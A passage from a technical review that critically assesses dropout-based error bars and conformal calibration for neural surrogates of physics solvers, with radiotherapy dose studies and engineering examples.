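The evidence for the range network is a histogram of predicted ranges that closely matches the exact distribution, but this is a weak test of the network's error bar. If the four inputs vary independently, the range has a standard deviation of 9.9%, or 12.2 mm, about three times the clinical uncertainty. Random surrogate errors with a standard deviation of 3 mm would widen the histogram only from 12.2 to 12.6 mm, so it would still match closely even if many individual predictions were wrong by more than a clinician could accept.

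Pim and Pryer also report that the estimated variance drifted downwards as they added dropout passes, and they call this expected. But their formula divides by $T-1$ and is unbiased, so more passes should make the estimate less noisy without lowering it on average. The drift may be chance, for example if an unusual pass came early in the sequence.

### Inputs shifted by two standard deviations

Pim and Pryer tested unfamiliar inputs by shifting the mean of the input distribution by two standard deviations. If all four inputs move, the new centre lies four standard deviations from the old one, and only about three of 1,000 training cases would be at least that far from the old centre. For these unfamiliar inputs, the predicted dose and its variance improved steadily with more training cases, while for familiar inputs both were stable even with few.

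From this experiment they conclude that dropout variance "correctly inflates out of distribution". They cite variance-inflation factors above 1 but give no values. A factor above 1 would not support this conclusion on its own, because dropout spread tends to grow with the size of the output. Moving all four means upwards lengthens the range from 12.3 to 16.8 cm. If the dropout standard deviation grew in proportion to the range, the variance would rise by a factor of 1.86 without any link to the missing data. Testing a shift towards shorter ranges, or comparing the growth in variance with the growth in error, would separate the two explanations.

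Pim and Pryer also write that dropout variance falls as the training set grows. But the variance for familiar inputs was stable, which does not support their claim and is closer to what Verdoja and Kyrki's formula predicts for a fixed dropout rate.

### A dropout rate that hardly mattered

Another experiment held the input at its mean, so that only dropout could cause spread in the predictions. Replacing ordinary layers with dropout layers raised the variance, but raising the dropout rate had little effect until the rate was high. For a shape network made of six dropout layers, the average variance was flat up to a rate of about 0.67 and then rose sharply, probably because the network could no longer train properly. The range network's variance rose slightly with the rate and became unstable at very high rates.

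This is surprising because, for fixed weights in a single layer, dropout variance is proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the dropout rate, and this factor grows nearly 40-fold between 0.05 and 0.67. In the ship-load study by Guth and colleagues, a higher rate did widen the error bars. Training can partly offset the increase in variance, because the squared error also penalises spread, but this would probably make the mean less accurate.

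The flat variance shows only that the width of the error bars doesn't depend on the dropout rate. Users might welcome this because the rate is an arbitrary setting, but Pim and Pryer do not report the error at each rate. If the error grew with the rate while the variance stayed the same, the error bars would become steadily more overconfident.

### Bone and water

The two-dimensional tests used TOPAS/Geant4 as the reference. The phantom, an artificial test object, was a block of water 15 cm long with a 5 cm slab of bone in the middle. In the first version, only the bone varied, with a standard deviation of 1 mm in its position and 2 mm in its thickness. Pim and Pryer ran 50 simulations of 250,000 protons for this version. They ran 100 simulations for the second, in which the beam's angle and energy also varied. The network returned the dose at 300,000 points, so its last layer alone had about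 154 million weights.

The surrogate predicted the base-10 logarithm of the dose, which keeps training stable but makes errors relative to the dose. An error of 0.1 is a factor of 1.26 in dose, and it adds the same amount to the training loss at the Bragg peak as at the low-dose edge of the beam, where the dose hardly matters.

When only the bone varied, the prediction agreed closely with the simulation. The variance was concentrated at the far edge of the dose and at the boundary between bone and water, and the errors were largest around that boundary. Pim and Pryer take this agreement between the variance and error maps as evidence that the uncertainty is meaningful, but the evidence is limited in two ways.

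First, the input part dominated the variance, so the match between total variance and error mostly shows that the dose is hard to predict where it is sensitive to the position of the bone. A map of how steeply the dose changes, which needs no dropout, might match the errors just as well.

The second limitation is that the error and variance maps cover only one input, the centre of the training distribution, where the surrogate should do best. Testing whether the variance ranks whole cases by their error would also require more than one input.

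In the second version, the surrogate underestimated the dose along the centre of the beam even at this favourable input. Pim and Pryer plot the comparison as log-dose, where a shortfall of 0.1 means 21% too little dose, but give no figure for the shortfall. The dropout variance was small and localised. The underestimate looks like a bias that the network shares with all its thinned copies, since training on 100 simulations of a very thin beam pointing in different directions will tend to make them all smooth the beam.

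They also write that dropout variance grew in both this phantom and the three-dimensional one when the beam's angle or energy differed from the training distribution. The published maps cannot show this because they are all for the central input, and in the three-dimensional phantom neither the average angle nor the energy varied.

### Three dimensions and the speed-up

The last phantom was a 40 cm cube of water, and the only inputs were horizontal and vertical shifts of the beam, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Pim and Pryer ran 100 simulations of a million protons each. The dropout variance was largest near the Bragg peak, and the input variance was largest along the beam's entry path. They show the mean and variance for the central beam, but no map of the error against the simulation.

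In uniform water, moving the beam sideways shifts the dose with it but does not change the range. One simulation, shifted as needed, would give nearly the same answers as the surrogate. The phantom experiment shows that a dropout network can produce 216,000 output values, but it does not test range errors. The grid also could not resolve small range errors, because each cell is 6.7 mm wide.

One simulation took 344.2 seconds and one evaluation of the surrogate took 0.0267 seconds, a speed-up of about 12,900. Pim and Pryer do not state how many dropout passes the surrogate's time includes. If it is a single pass, 1,000 passes run one after another take 27 seconds, and the speed-up falls to about 13. Running the passes in parallel would recover much of the lost speed. The 100 training simulations also took about 9.6 hours, so the surrogate saves time only for someone who needs many more than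 100 dose calculations. The speed-up is relative to TOPAS, and Pim and Pryer mention that faster particle codes exist for graphics processors.

### Coverage without figures

Pim and Pryer conclude that their error bars "align with empirical coverage" after a conformal adjustment, which sets the interval widths from errors on held-out runs. They announce curves comparing stated and observed coverage from 50% to 95% for every experiment, but the paper contains none. It also omits coverage percentages and the number of held-out runs used in the adjustment. As of December 2025, the public record listed no later version of the preprint, which Pim and Pryer submitted on 16 September 2025.

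The claim may well be true, because the adjustment widens intervals until they cover enough held-out values. But it would be evidence for the adjustment, not for dropout, and it wouldn't show whether the bad predictions are the ones with wide intervals.

### Solvers, plans and scans

All these phantoms are artificial, and Pim and Pryer name patient scans as the next step. Other groups have tested error bars on patient data, but not all of their networks are surrogates for a solver.

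In *BayesDose*, Voss, Neishabouri and colleagues (2023) trained a network on TOPAS/Geant4 simulations of single thin proton beams. In *Deep learning for dose-averaged linear energy transfer estimation*, Kieslich, Singh and colleagues (2026) also imitated particle simulations, but to estimate the energy protons deposit per unit of path length, which affects how much damage a given dose does.

*A comparison of Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrap aggregation* (Nguyen, Sadeghnejad Barkousaraie and colleagues, 2020) and *Toward Actionable Digital Twins for Radiation-Based Imaging and Therapy* (Huang and Soykan, 2026) use networks to predict the dose that a finished X-ray treatment plan would deliver, given a scan and the outlines of the tumour and organs. Two planners can reach different acceptable plans for the same patient, so part of the apparent error is a difference in their choices, and no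 solver run can determine which dose is right. *Feasibility of Monte Carlo dropout-based uncertainty maps* (Galapon, Thummerer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a network to turn a magnetic resonance image into a synthetic CT scan, which is then used to calculate the dose.

| Study | The network imitates | Source of the error bar | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pim and Pryer | A dose formula and a particle simulation | Dropout | Artificial phantoms |
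| Voss and colleagues | A particle simulation | Learned weight distributions | Phantoms and six lung patients |
| Kieslich and colleagues | A particle simulation | Ensemble of five networks | Brain-tumour patients |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Treatment plans | Dropout, and 24 separate networks | 100 head-and-neck patients |
| Huang and Soykan | Treatment plans | Dropout | 100 head-and-neck patients |
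| Galapon and colleagues | CT scans | Dropout | Paired patient scans |

None of these studies tests dropout on patients with a network that imitates a particle simulation, so the evidence for that use has to come from related cases.

### Learned weight distributions in lung tissue

*BayesDose*, the most closely related study, uses a Bayesian neural network and computes the mean and standard deviation of its predictions over 100 random draws of the weights. Voss and colleagues trained one version on 2,500 water phantoms with inserts of different density and another on 1,000 geometries from one lung patient, both at 104.25 MeV. Running the 100 draws in parallel took 67 milliseconds per beam, about eight times as long as one run of an ordinary network.

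The table shows how many points had errors larger than a given number of standard deviations, alongside the values for a Gaussian distribution. The counts leave out points with very small dose differences.

| Error larger than | Gaussian | Phantoms | Lung patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 1.38% | 11.45% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.48% | 7.92% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.19% | 5.56% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.09% | 3.87% |
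| 5 | 0.00006% | 0.04% | 2.67% |

Most of the phantom error bars are too wide, but a few are far too narrow. Voss and colleagues conclude that the error bars are too wide because the percentages are "consistently too low". That is true up to three standard deviations, but errors beyond four are 14 times as common as they should be, and errors beyond five about 700 times. In the phantom case with the most errors beyond three standard deviations, the network placed the Bragg peak too deep behind a cavity. Its uncertainty there was high, but too small to cover the error.

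In the lung patient, 2.67% of points were off by more than five standard deviations. Voss and colleagues trace many of these to artefacts from rotating the scan to line up with the beam. The test was also fairly easy, because it used other beams through the same patient, only 5° apart in direction.

The harder test used five other lung patients. Voss and colleagues scored each beam by its gamma pass rate, the usual measure of agreement between two dose distributions. For a point $r$ in the reference dose $D_{\text{ref}}$, it searches the predicted dose $D$ for the best match nearby:

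$$\gamma(r) = \min_{r'}\sqrt{\frac{\lVert r'-r\rVert^2}{\Delta d^2}+\frac{\big(D(r')-D_{\text{ref}}(r)\big)^2}{\Delta D^2}}$$

The point passes if $\gamma \le 1$. With the main tolerances of $\Delta d$ = 3 mm and $\Delta D$ = 1%, the average pass rate was between 96% and 99% for every patient. But the distance tolerance allows small range errors to pass. For example, a surrogate that shifted the whole dose by 2 mm would have $\gamma \le 0.67$ everywhere, so every point would pass.

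If the uncertainty is informative, beams with a higher average standard deviation should have lower pass rates. With a 2 mm tolerance, the correlation between the two was −0.50, or −0.70 without Patient 1, whose tissue densities covered a wider range than those in training. With a 1 mm tolerance, which better detects small range errors, the correlation was only about −0.35 with or without Patient 1. The uncertainty was therefore less informative under the stricter criterion.

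Monte Carlo dropout missed the worst-predicted beam of all, also from Patient 1, which had a pass rate of 73% but a low average uncertainty. Briefly training the model further on Patient 5, who had the second-widest range of densities, raised Patient 1's average pass rate from 96.3% to 97.9% and strengthened the overall correlation from −0.50 to −0.74. Voss and colleagues point out that a simple check of the scan's density range would have identified Patient 1 without an uncertainty estimate.

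### Dropout inside and outside the tumour

Nguyen and colleagues compared dropout with bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, in which each of several networks trains on a random part of the data. They trained one dropout network on 200 patients and 24 bagging networks on 160 patients each, then took 24 predictions from each method for each of 100 test patients. Bagging had a smaller average error, 2.62 gray (Gy, the unit of dose) compared with 2.87 Gy for dropout. The highest prescribed dose was 70 Gy. Training took 1,373 hours for bagging and 57 hours for the dropout network.

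| | Dropout | Bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of error and uncertainty, outside the target | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of error and uncertainty, inside the target | 0.026 | 0.27 |
| Multiplier needed outside the target | 2.26 | 2.19 |
| Multiplier needed inside the target | 0.60 | 1.90 |

Inside the target (the tumour with its safety margin), the dropout error bar carried almost no information about the error. Based on the multipliers that Nguyen and colleagues fitted on 40 other patients, the error bars were too narrow by more than a factor of two outside the target and too wide inside it, so no single multiplier could correct both regions. This is probably because dropout variance tends to increase with the size of the output, and the dose is highest in the target.

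After each region was scaled separately, the dropout error bar was larger than the error at 70.8% of points, close to the 68% expected of one standard deviation. Error bars can therefore have roughly the right coverage while ranking errors inside the tumour no better than chance. The scaling can also miss a systematic error. It uses the standard deviation of the ratio of error to uncertainty, which subtracts the average ratio, so the multiplier would not change if the predicted dose were too low by the same multiple of the error bar throughout a region.

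Huang and Soykan used the same collection of patients for a dropout network within a larger planning system. Its mean error over 100 test patients was 2.65 Gy. For one patient, they plotted how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. The 95% bands were narrow, but the predicted and reference curves visibly differed. They warn that narrow intervals do not guarantee an accurate dose, and present the uncertainty map as a check that the software works, not as a calibration result.

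### From image errors to range errors

In radiotherapy, dropout uncertainty correlates best with error for synthetic CT scans. Galapon and colleagues trained two types of network on 101 pairs of scans and computed uncertainty maps from ten dropout passes. An earlier abstract of the work, in *Proceedings to the 61st Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group* (2023), reports a test set of 20 pairs. The correlation between the uncertainty and the error in CT numbers, which measure tissue density, was 0.92 for both networks. The correlation was 0.66 and 0.62 for the error in proton range, and 0.65 and 0.67 for the dose error.

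A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation in the dose error. A map of image uncertainty cannot fully predict errors in range, because image errors along a beam can cancel. If the synthetic scan is too dense in one place and not dense enough in another, the range may still be right. Adding up variances along the beam does not capture this cancellation.

*Modeling dose uncertainty in cone-beam computed tomography* (2025) avoids this problem by carrying the uncertainty through the dose calculation. The method generates 50 synthetic scans with dropout, adds random noise of a size the network has learned, calculates the dose on each scan and reports an interval of three standard deviations either side of the mean. The cancellation then happens within each calculation, but the dose engine has to run 50 times.

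Even a perfect error bar of this kind covers only the network's errors in depicting the patient at the time of the scan. *A digital-twin framework for forecasting treatment-day imaging with contour uncertainty* (2026) deals with changes in anatomy before a later treatment day, a separate uncertainty that dropout does not measure. It also cites a review that found that dropout and ensembles are the dominant uncertainty methods in radiotherapy and that there is no standard for reporting them.

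### A large test with real patients

Kieslich and colleagues had 605 treatment plans from 570 patients at centres in Dresden, Essen and Boston. Their study is the largest check discussed here of a solver surrogate's uncertainty on proton patients, but their results concern ensembles, and they name dropout only as an option for later work. The plans used pencil-beam scanning, which steers thin beams across the tumour, and double scattering, which spreads one beam and shapes it with hardware.

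For each plan, the median variance of five networks was compared with the median error. When networks trained on scanned beams predicted new scanned plans from the same centre, the rank correlation was 0.85. When networks trained on scattered beams predicted those scanned-beam plans, the rank correlation fell to 0.22, and the average error was 0.54 keV/μm, compared with 0.22 keV/μm on held-out scattered plans. Variance was thus a weaker guide to which plans had larger errors when the surrogate was used outside its training technique. Kato, Kadoya and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of deep learning–based dose conversion model in proton beam therapy*, note that it is also unclear which tumour sites a dose network has to train on before it works on the rest.

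No reference simulations existed for the 96 Boston patients, so Kieslich and colleagues used the uncertainty to estimate the error. The scattered-beam networks disagreed less on the Boston plans than on the scanned-beam plans, and the researchers infer from this that the average error was below 0.54 keV/μm. This assumes that lower disagreement means lower error in a new hospital. That relationship was weak when the same networks were tested against reference simulations on plans that used a different technique, with correlations of 0.22 in Dresden and 0.37 in Essen. Kieslich and colleagues accept that such estimates cannot fully replace a comparison with reference simulations.

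## Adjusting the error bars with extra solver runs

Engineers can use extra solver runs to correct dropout error bars that are too wide or too narrow, as Pim and Pryer say they did for their dose surrogate. These runs must not have been used for training or tuning. The correction works well for the average width of the error bars but much less well for their ranking.

### One multiplier for every error bar

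The simplest repair multiplies every dropout standard deviation by the same constant $c$. If the errors are Gaussian, the best constant is the one that minimises the negative log predictive density of the held-out runs. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$c^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} z_k^2$$

so $c$ is the z-RMS. Anderson and colleagues had a similar aim when they tuned the keep rate of their fusion surrogate, but every rate they tried took a newly trained network, and a multiplier takes none.

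The Gaussian assumption gives poor intervals when a few errors are very large. In the earlier example with 95 residuals of 0.5 and five of 20, $c$ is 4.5. The rescaled 68% interval then covers 95% of the points, because the five large residuals widen the error bars of all the others. Conformal prediction avoids the assumption by taking the multiplier for the required coverage from the held-out errors.

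### Split conformal prediction

The "split" is between the solver runs that train the surrogate and the runs that calibrate it. For a surrogate that predicts a single number, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the trained network and run the solver on $n$ new inputs, drawn at random from the cases the surrogate will face.
2. Make the usual dropout passes for each of these inputs, and compute the score $s_i = |y_i-\mu_i|/\sigma_i$, the absolute error divided by the dropout standard deviation.
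3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of misses to accept. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the multiplier $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, report the interval $\mu \pm q\,\sigma$.

With 99 calibration runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 6.2. For calibrated Gaussian error bars, that score would be about 2, so the dropout error bars are roughly three times too narrow. The bumper prediction of 180 mm, with a dropout standard deviation of 2.9 mm, now has an interval of 162 to 198 mm. This includes the solver's value of 195 mm, which the original error bar of 174 to 186 mm did not include.

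The guarantee rests on a ranking argument, which Wu and colleagues set out for nuclear engineers. Put the score of the new case among the 99 calibration scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The interval contains the solver's value exactly when the new score takes one of the first 95 places, and the probability of that is 95%. In general,

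$$P\big(|y_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{new}}| \le q\,\sigma_{\text{new}}\big) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

The coverage guarantee requires the new case and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent random draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the errors, the accuracy of the surrogate or the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. A useless $\sigma$ would still give 95% coverage, but the intervals would be wide or badly placed.

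New cases need as many dropout passes as the calibration runs, because fewer passes give noisier standard deviations and change the distribution of the scores. A dropout standard deviation of zero makes the score infinite, so some implementations add a small constant to the denominator. If dropout is off by mistake, the denominator equals that constant for every case, and all the intervals have the same width.

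### What the average hides

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one set of 99 runs may be higher or lower. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, use the exact distribution of this coverage, which is Beta with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$ when the runs are independent and the scores have no ties. With $n = 99$ and $k = 95$, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 91%.

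The guarantee is also an average over new cases. Suppose nine cases in ten are easy, with errors of standard deviation 1 mm, and the tenth is hard, with 4 mm, but dropout assigns 1 mm to both kinds. With plenty of calibration runs, the multiplier $q$ is about 2.9. The intervals then cover 99.6% of the easy cases and 53% of the hard ones, which averages 95%. The guarantee holds even though nearly half of the hard predictions fall outside their intervals. A larger multiplier would cover more of the hard cases but would not separate them from the easy ones, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

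The coverage guarantee doesn't hold for a new kind of case. Suppose the errors triple on an unfamiliar car body while the dropout standard deviation stays the same, a growth ratio of one third. Every score triples, so the multiplier of 6.2 covers only the cases that would have scored below 2.07 on the old body. If the scores follow the absolute values of a Gaussian, coverage falls from 95% to 49%. Restoring 95% coverage takes a multiplier of 18.6, and finding it requires solver runs on the new body.

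Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024) adjusted dropout error bars this way in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*. They trained surrogates on waves travelling at one speed and then applied them at half that speed, where the dropout error bars were far too narrow. After calibration with solver runs at the half speed, the intervals had the intended coverage. They correctly describe these error bars as valid outside the training distribution, but the result does not help a user who has no solver runs from the new regime.

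### A pipeline caught by an anchor

El Mekkaoui, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) combined dropout with conformal intervals in *Neural Networks based Conformal Prediction for Pipeline Structural Response*. Their surrogate predicted the peak compressive strain in subsea pipelines hooked and dragged by a ship's anchor, using eleven inputs. The data came from about 500 runs of their reference solver, a three-dimensional finite-element model, with ten data points per run.

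They repeated the whole procedure 100 times. Each time, they set aside about five runs for testing and split the rest into 90% for training and 10% (about 50 runs) for calibration. All ten points of a run stayed in the same group. They tried dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and used the score described above.

At dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.4, intervals of two dropout standard deviations covered too few of the solver's values. Conformal prediction brought the average coverage to about 95% at every rate. At a rate of 0.5, the raw intervals were already close, and conformal prediction raised their coverage from 93.9% to 95.3% while making them 18% wider. Conformal prediction therefore helped most when the dropout rate was badly chosen. On this problem, raising the rate hardly changed accuracy.

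The test does not establish coverage for real accidents. El Mekkaoui and colleagues chose the 500 inputs by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them evenly over the input range. Shuffled runs from this design are exchangeable, so the cross-validation is fair. But real anchor accidents follow the statistics of ship traffic, and coverage may be lower if they are concentrated where the surrogate is inaccurate. The surrogate is also meant for computing a probability of failure, which depends on rare, severe cases that a 95% interval can miss without breaking its guarantee.

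### One point or the whole field

Most surrogates return a field, so each calibration run has a score at every point. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of run $i$ at point $j$. There are several ways to reduce these scores to a multiplier, and they give different guarantees.

| Calibration | Score used | What holds in at least 95% of new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Per point | $s_{ij}$, with a separate multiplier for each point $j$ | One given point lies inside its interval |
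| Whole field | The largest $s_{ij}$ in run $i$ | Every point lies inside its interval |
| Fraction of the field | The value that 90% of the $s_{ij}$ in run $i$ do not exceed | At least 90% of the points lie inside |

Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated the error bars separately at each point. Because each point has its own multiplier, this can correct places where the error bar is always too narrow, but it cannot change how the cases rank by error-bar width at any one point. If the solver's value falls outside the error bar in 5% of cases at each point, the misses may be a few scattered points in every case or the whole field in one case out of twenty.

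Kobayashi, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators*, found something close to the second pattern. They calibrated a dropout surrogate separately at each point for turbulence in a box with a moving lid, stress in a stretched metal specimen, and the daily dose of cosmic radiation at 65,341 places on the ground.

| Problem | Calibration runs | Average coverage | Worst test case |
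|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | 493 | 99.7% | 92.6% |
| Metal specimen | 2,384 | 99.0% | 53.3% |
| Cosmic radiation | 1,601 | 98.6% | 1.1% |

Average coverage exceeded the 95% target because Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied the conformal widths by a further 1.96, which is not part of split conformal prediction. Although this made the intervals nearly twice as wide as the method requires, they still failed in two cases that a user who looked only at the average would not have expected. On one day, almost the entire radiation map lay outside the intervals. In the worst case for the metal specimen, the surrogate was wrong by 28.5%, and the intervals were too narrow around the place where the metal thins.

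The whole-field score rules out such surprises in 95% of cases, but the intervals then have to be wide enough for the worst point. Wang, Gang and Deng (2026), in *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations*, applied this score to a turbulent flow on a grid of 64 by 64 points at ten future times, or 40,960 outputs. They used 800 solver runs for training, 200 for calibration and 200 for testing, and shuffled the calibration and test runs 1,000 times. All the methods they compared reached the 96% target, but the average half-widths of the intervals differed greatly.

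| Source of the local scale | Average half-width |
|---|---|
| None (the same width everywhere) | 4.19 |
| Dropout, 20 passes | 8.53 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.40 |
| Second network trained to predict the error | 16.78 |
| Disagreement with a network trained on slightly noisy data | 3.79 |

Dividing by the dropout standard deviation made the error bars twice as wide as they were without dropout, probably in part because of sampling noise. If the outputs are Gaussian, the standard deviation estimated from 20 passes will be less than half its true size at roughly 15 of the 40,960 points, and a single such point can set the score for a whole run. The comparison was also uneven, because Wang and colleagues averaged their own scale over windows of 15 by 15 points but describe no smoothing of the dropout scale. Without smoothing, the half-width for their own scale rose from 3.79 to 83.6, so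 smoothing might have narrowed the dropout error bars a lot too.

The fraction-of-the-field guarantee is a compromise between the other two. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2024) introduced a version for neural operators, which was the only method in the paper's test on car surface pressure to reach its target of 98%. Stent and Boullé dropped that version's safety correction for the points between grid points and proved that the guarantee on the grid holds without it. On Darcy flow, with 500 calibration runs and a target of covering 90% of the points in 90% of cases, the earlier method covered that share of the points in about 98% of cases, and its multipliers were 1.2 to 2.4 times as large as the new method's. The new method's coverage matched the Beta law over 3,000 random splits.

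Stent and Boullé used a second network to supply the local scale, but their proof holds for any positive estimate of the error at each point, including a dropout standard deviation. The guarantee applies only to the grid used for calibration. When Stent and Boullé ran their surrogates directly on a finer grid, coverage was zero. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) extends conformal guarantees from a fixed grid to whole functions, so that engineers can use the intervals when they optimise a design.

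### Whether dropout is worth using as the scale

The $\sigma$ in the score can be any positive number, and the simplest choice is 1 everywhere. The multiplier is then an error in physical units, every interval has the same width, and each prediction takes only one pass of the network. The extra passes for dropout are worthwhile only if the intervals become narrower at the same coverage or the wide intervals fall where the errors are large.

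The results of Gopakumar and colleagues allow this comparison on five problems. Their target was 90%, and the widths are averages in normalised units.

| Problem | Raw dropout coverage | Width, dropout scale | Width, no scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson equation | 97.5% | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Convection and diffusion | 88.4% | 0.164 | 0.266 |
| Waves | 4.5% | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Waves, changed conditions | 32.8% | 0.669 | 0.330 |
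| Navier–Stokes flow, changed conditions | 7.5% | 0.448 | 0.381 |

Calibration brought the coverage of the dropout intervals to within about one percentage point of 90% on all five problems, even where it had been 4.5%. The calibrated dropout intervals were narrower than the unscaled intervals on two problems and wider on three. The comparison slightly favors dropout on the two problems where its intervals were narrower, because the unscaled intervals covered 92.6% and 94.9% there, above the 90% target. The networks with and without dropout may also have differed in accuracy.

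In a heat-conduction test in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* with 200 calibration runs, the unscaled intervals covered 88.9% of the test pixels and the dropout-scaled ones 89.1%, both with an average width of 0.019. The scaled version took 107 milliseconds per prediction and the unscaled one 2.1. Raw intervals of two dropout standard deviations were wider, at 0.021, but covered only 77.2%. That is better than in the paper's comparison of dropout rates, though still short of 90%. The unscaled intervals have constant width and covered more despite being narrower, so much of the dropout width must have been at pixels that didn't need it.

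That study pooled the scores of all pixels from all calibration runs and treated them as exchangeable. With 1,024 pixels per run, this gives 204,800 scores, but pixels from the same run share much of their error, so the effective size of the calibration set is closer to 200. Pooling controls the average coverage over runs and pixels only approximately, and it does not protect against a run like the worst radiation day.

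Another option is to train a second model to predict the size of the error. Wu and colleagues also tried this in the artificial test in which dropout gave a nearly constant band. Unscaled conformal intervals also had constant width, as they must. Intervals scaled by a second model followed the true spread closely when that model was made of decision trees, and less well when it was a neural network. A second model needs its own data. Stent and Boullé typically reserve about 30% of their runs for it and 10% for calibration. Wang and colleagues had to halve the training set to make room for one, and it gave by far the widest intervals in their comparison. Dropout needs no runs for a second model, which is the best reason to use it as a scale when solver runs are scarce.

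### Learning the noise from held-out runs

Conformal prediction leaves the network as it is. Brito (2026), in *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates*, instead uses held-out runs during training, to set how much randomness the network contains. In the main version, the network multiplies its internal values by random factors,

$$h \to h\,(1+\sigma\varepsilon)$$

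where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ its strength. This resembles dropout with an adjustable rate. The ordinary weights learn from the training runs. After every fifth training step, the algorithm takes a batch of held-out data and adjusts only the noise strengths, so as to make the held-out values more probable. If the network fits its training runs much better than the held-out ones, the noise grows.

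Unlike concrete dropout, the method needs no entropy term to keep the noise from collapsing, because the held-out error prevents this. The learned noise shrank as the training set grew.

Brito tested the method on APEBench, a benchmark of simulated trajectories for neural surrogates of differential equations. The surrogate was a Fourier neural operator that predicted the next state of a one-dimensional system at 160 points. In most tests, part of the field was hidden. Brito compared the method with dropout at a fixed rate of 0.1 and with ensembles of three networks, and scored each by the average gap between stated and observed coverage at nine levels from 10% to 90%.

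| Share of the field observed | Learned noise | Dropout | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.030 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 60% | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| 80% | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.061 | 0.370 | 0.294 |

In a second test, the learned noise also had the smallest gap at all four training-set sizes. On likelihood scores, which depend on accuracy as well as calibration, the learned noise was best in two of the eight settings, dropout in three and the ensemble in three.

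The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its noise was fitted to held-out data while the dropout rate stayed at 0.1 throughout. Brito argues that tuning the rate for each setting would defeat the purpose of a method that needs no tuning by hand. But scaling the dropout error bars by one multiplier, fitted on the same held-out data, would have taken almost no extra work, and it would show how much of the gain comes from learning the noise inside the network and how much from having seen held-out errors. The tests also cover only single steps, so they don't show whether the error bars stay calibrated over a long rollout. The method has no coverage guarantee, and adding one with a conformal step would need a third set of runs, because the held-out runs have already influenced the network.

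### The price in solver runs

Calibration runs come from the same slow solver as the training runs. If $k$ exceeds $n$, there is no $k$-th smallest score and the interval is infinite, so calibration needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ runs, which is 19 for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. At this minimum, the multiplier is the largest score, so one unusual run determines the width of every interval.

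For the bumper beam, 99 runs take about 25 hours on a desktop workstation and outnumber the 90 simulations that Chavare ran for the whole study. For the BISON fuel-rod code, they take 7,920 processor-hours. For a full-vehicle crash, the 999 runs for 99.9% coverage would take millions of processor-hours. Engineers who care about one failure in a thousand are therefore the least likely to have enough computing time for the calibration.

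Small sets are also unreliable. With 19 runs, the average coverage is 95%, but one calibration set in twenty delivers less than about 85%.

A user who wants confidence in their particular calibration set, not just in the average over possible sets, can apply Wilks' rule to the scores. In the worked example with 99 runs, this means using the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, which widens the intervals.

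After retraining the surrogate, the user can compute new scores from the stored solver results instead of repeating the runs, provided those runs were not used for training or for choosing the settings. The user needs new runs when the mesh changes or when the surrogate is applied to a different range of designs.

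## Using the variance to decide when to run the solver

Usually, the surrogate predicts every case and the reference solver reruns the flagged ones. The software makes the dropout passes and reduces the error bars to one number per case, such as the standard deviation of the peak intrusion or the average standard deviation over the field. It flags the case if that number exceeds the threshold. The solver then reruns the whole case, because most solvers cannot recompute only the doubtful part of a field without special handling at its edges.

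### What a flag saves and what it lets through

Suppose a user makes 10,000 queries and the surrogate gets 100 of them badly wrong. The flag catches 60% of the bad predictions and raises a false alarm on 10% of the good ones. It therefore sends 60 + 990 = 1,050 cases to the solver and accepts 8,950, of which 40 are bad. The share of bad predictions falls from 1% of all cases to 0.45% of the accepted ones. Sending 1,050 random cases to the solver would have left it at 1% on average.

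For the bumper beam, each solver run takes 15 minutes, so the solver would need 2,500 hours for all 10,000 cases and about 260 hours for the flagged ones. If the solver has to run on 10.5% of the cases, the combined system can be at most 9.5 times as fast as the solver alone, even if the surrogate is 10,000 times as fast.

Lowering the threshold sends more inputs to the solver but misses fewer bad predictions. The next table assumes that the uncertainty scores of good and bad predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that flagging 10% of the good predictions also flags 60% of the bad ones. This gives an AUROC of 0.86.

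| False-alarm rate | Bad predictions caught | Cases sent to the solver | Bad among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 of 100 | 120 | 79 of 9,880 (0.80%) |
| 10% | 60 | 1,050 | 40 of 8,950 (0.45%) |
| 30% | 84 | 3,054 | 16 of 6,946 (0.23%) |
| 50% | 94 | 5,044 | 6 of 4,956 (0.12%) |
| 79% | 99 | 7,875 | 1 of 2,125 (0.05%) |

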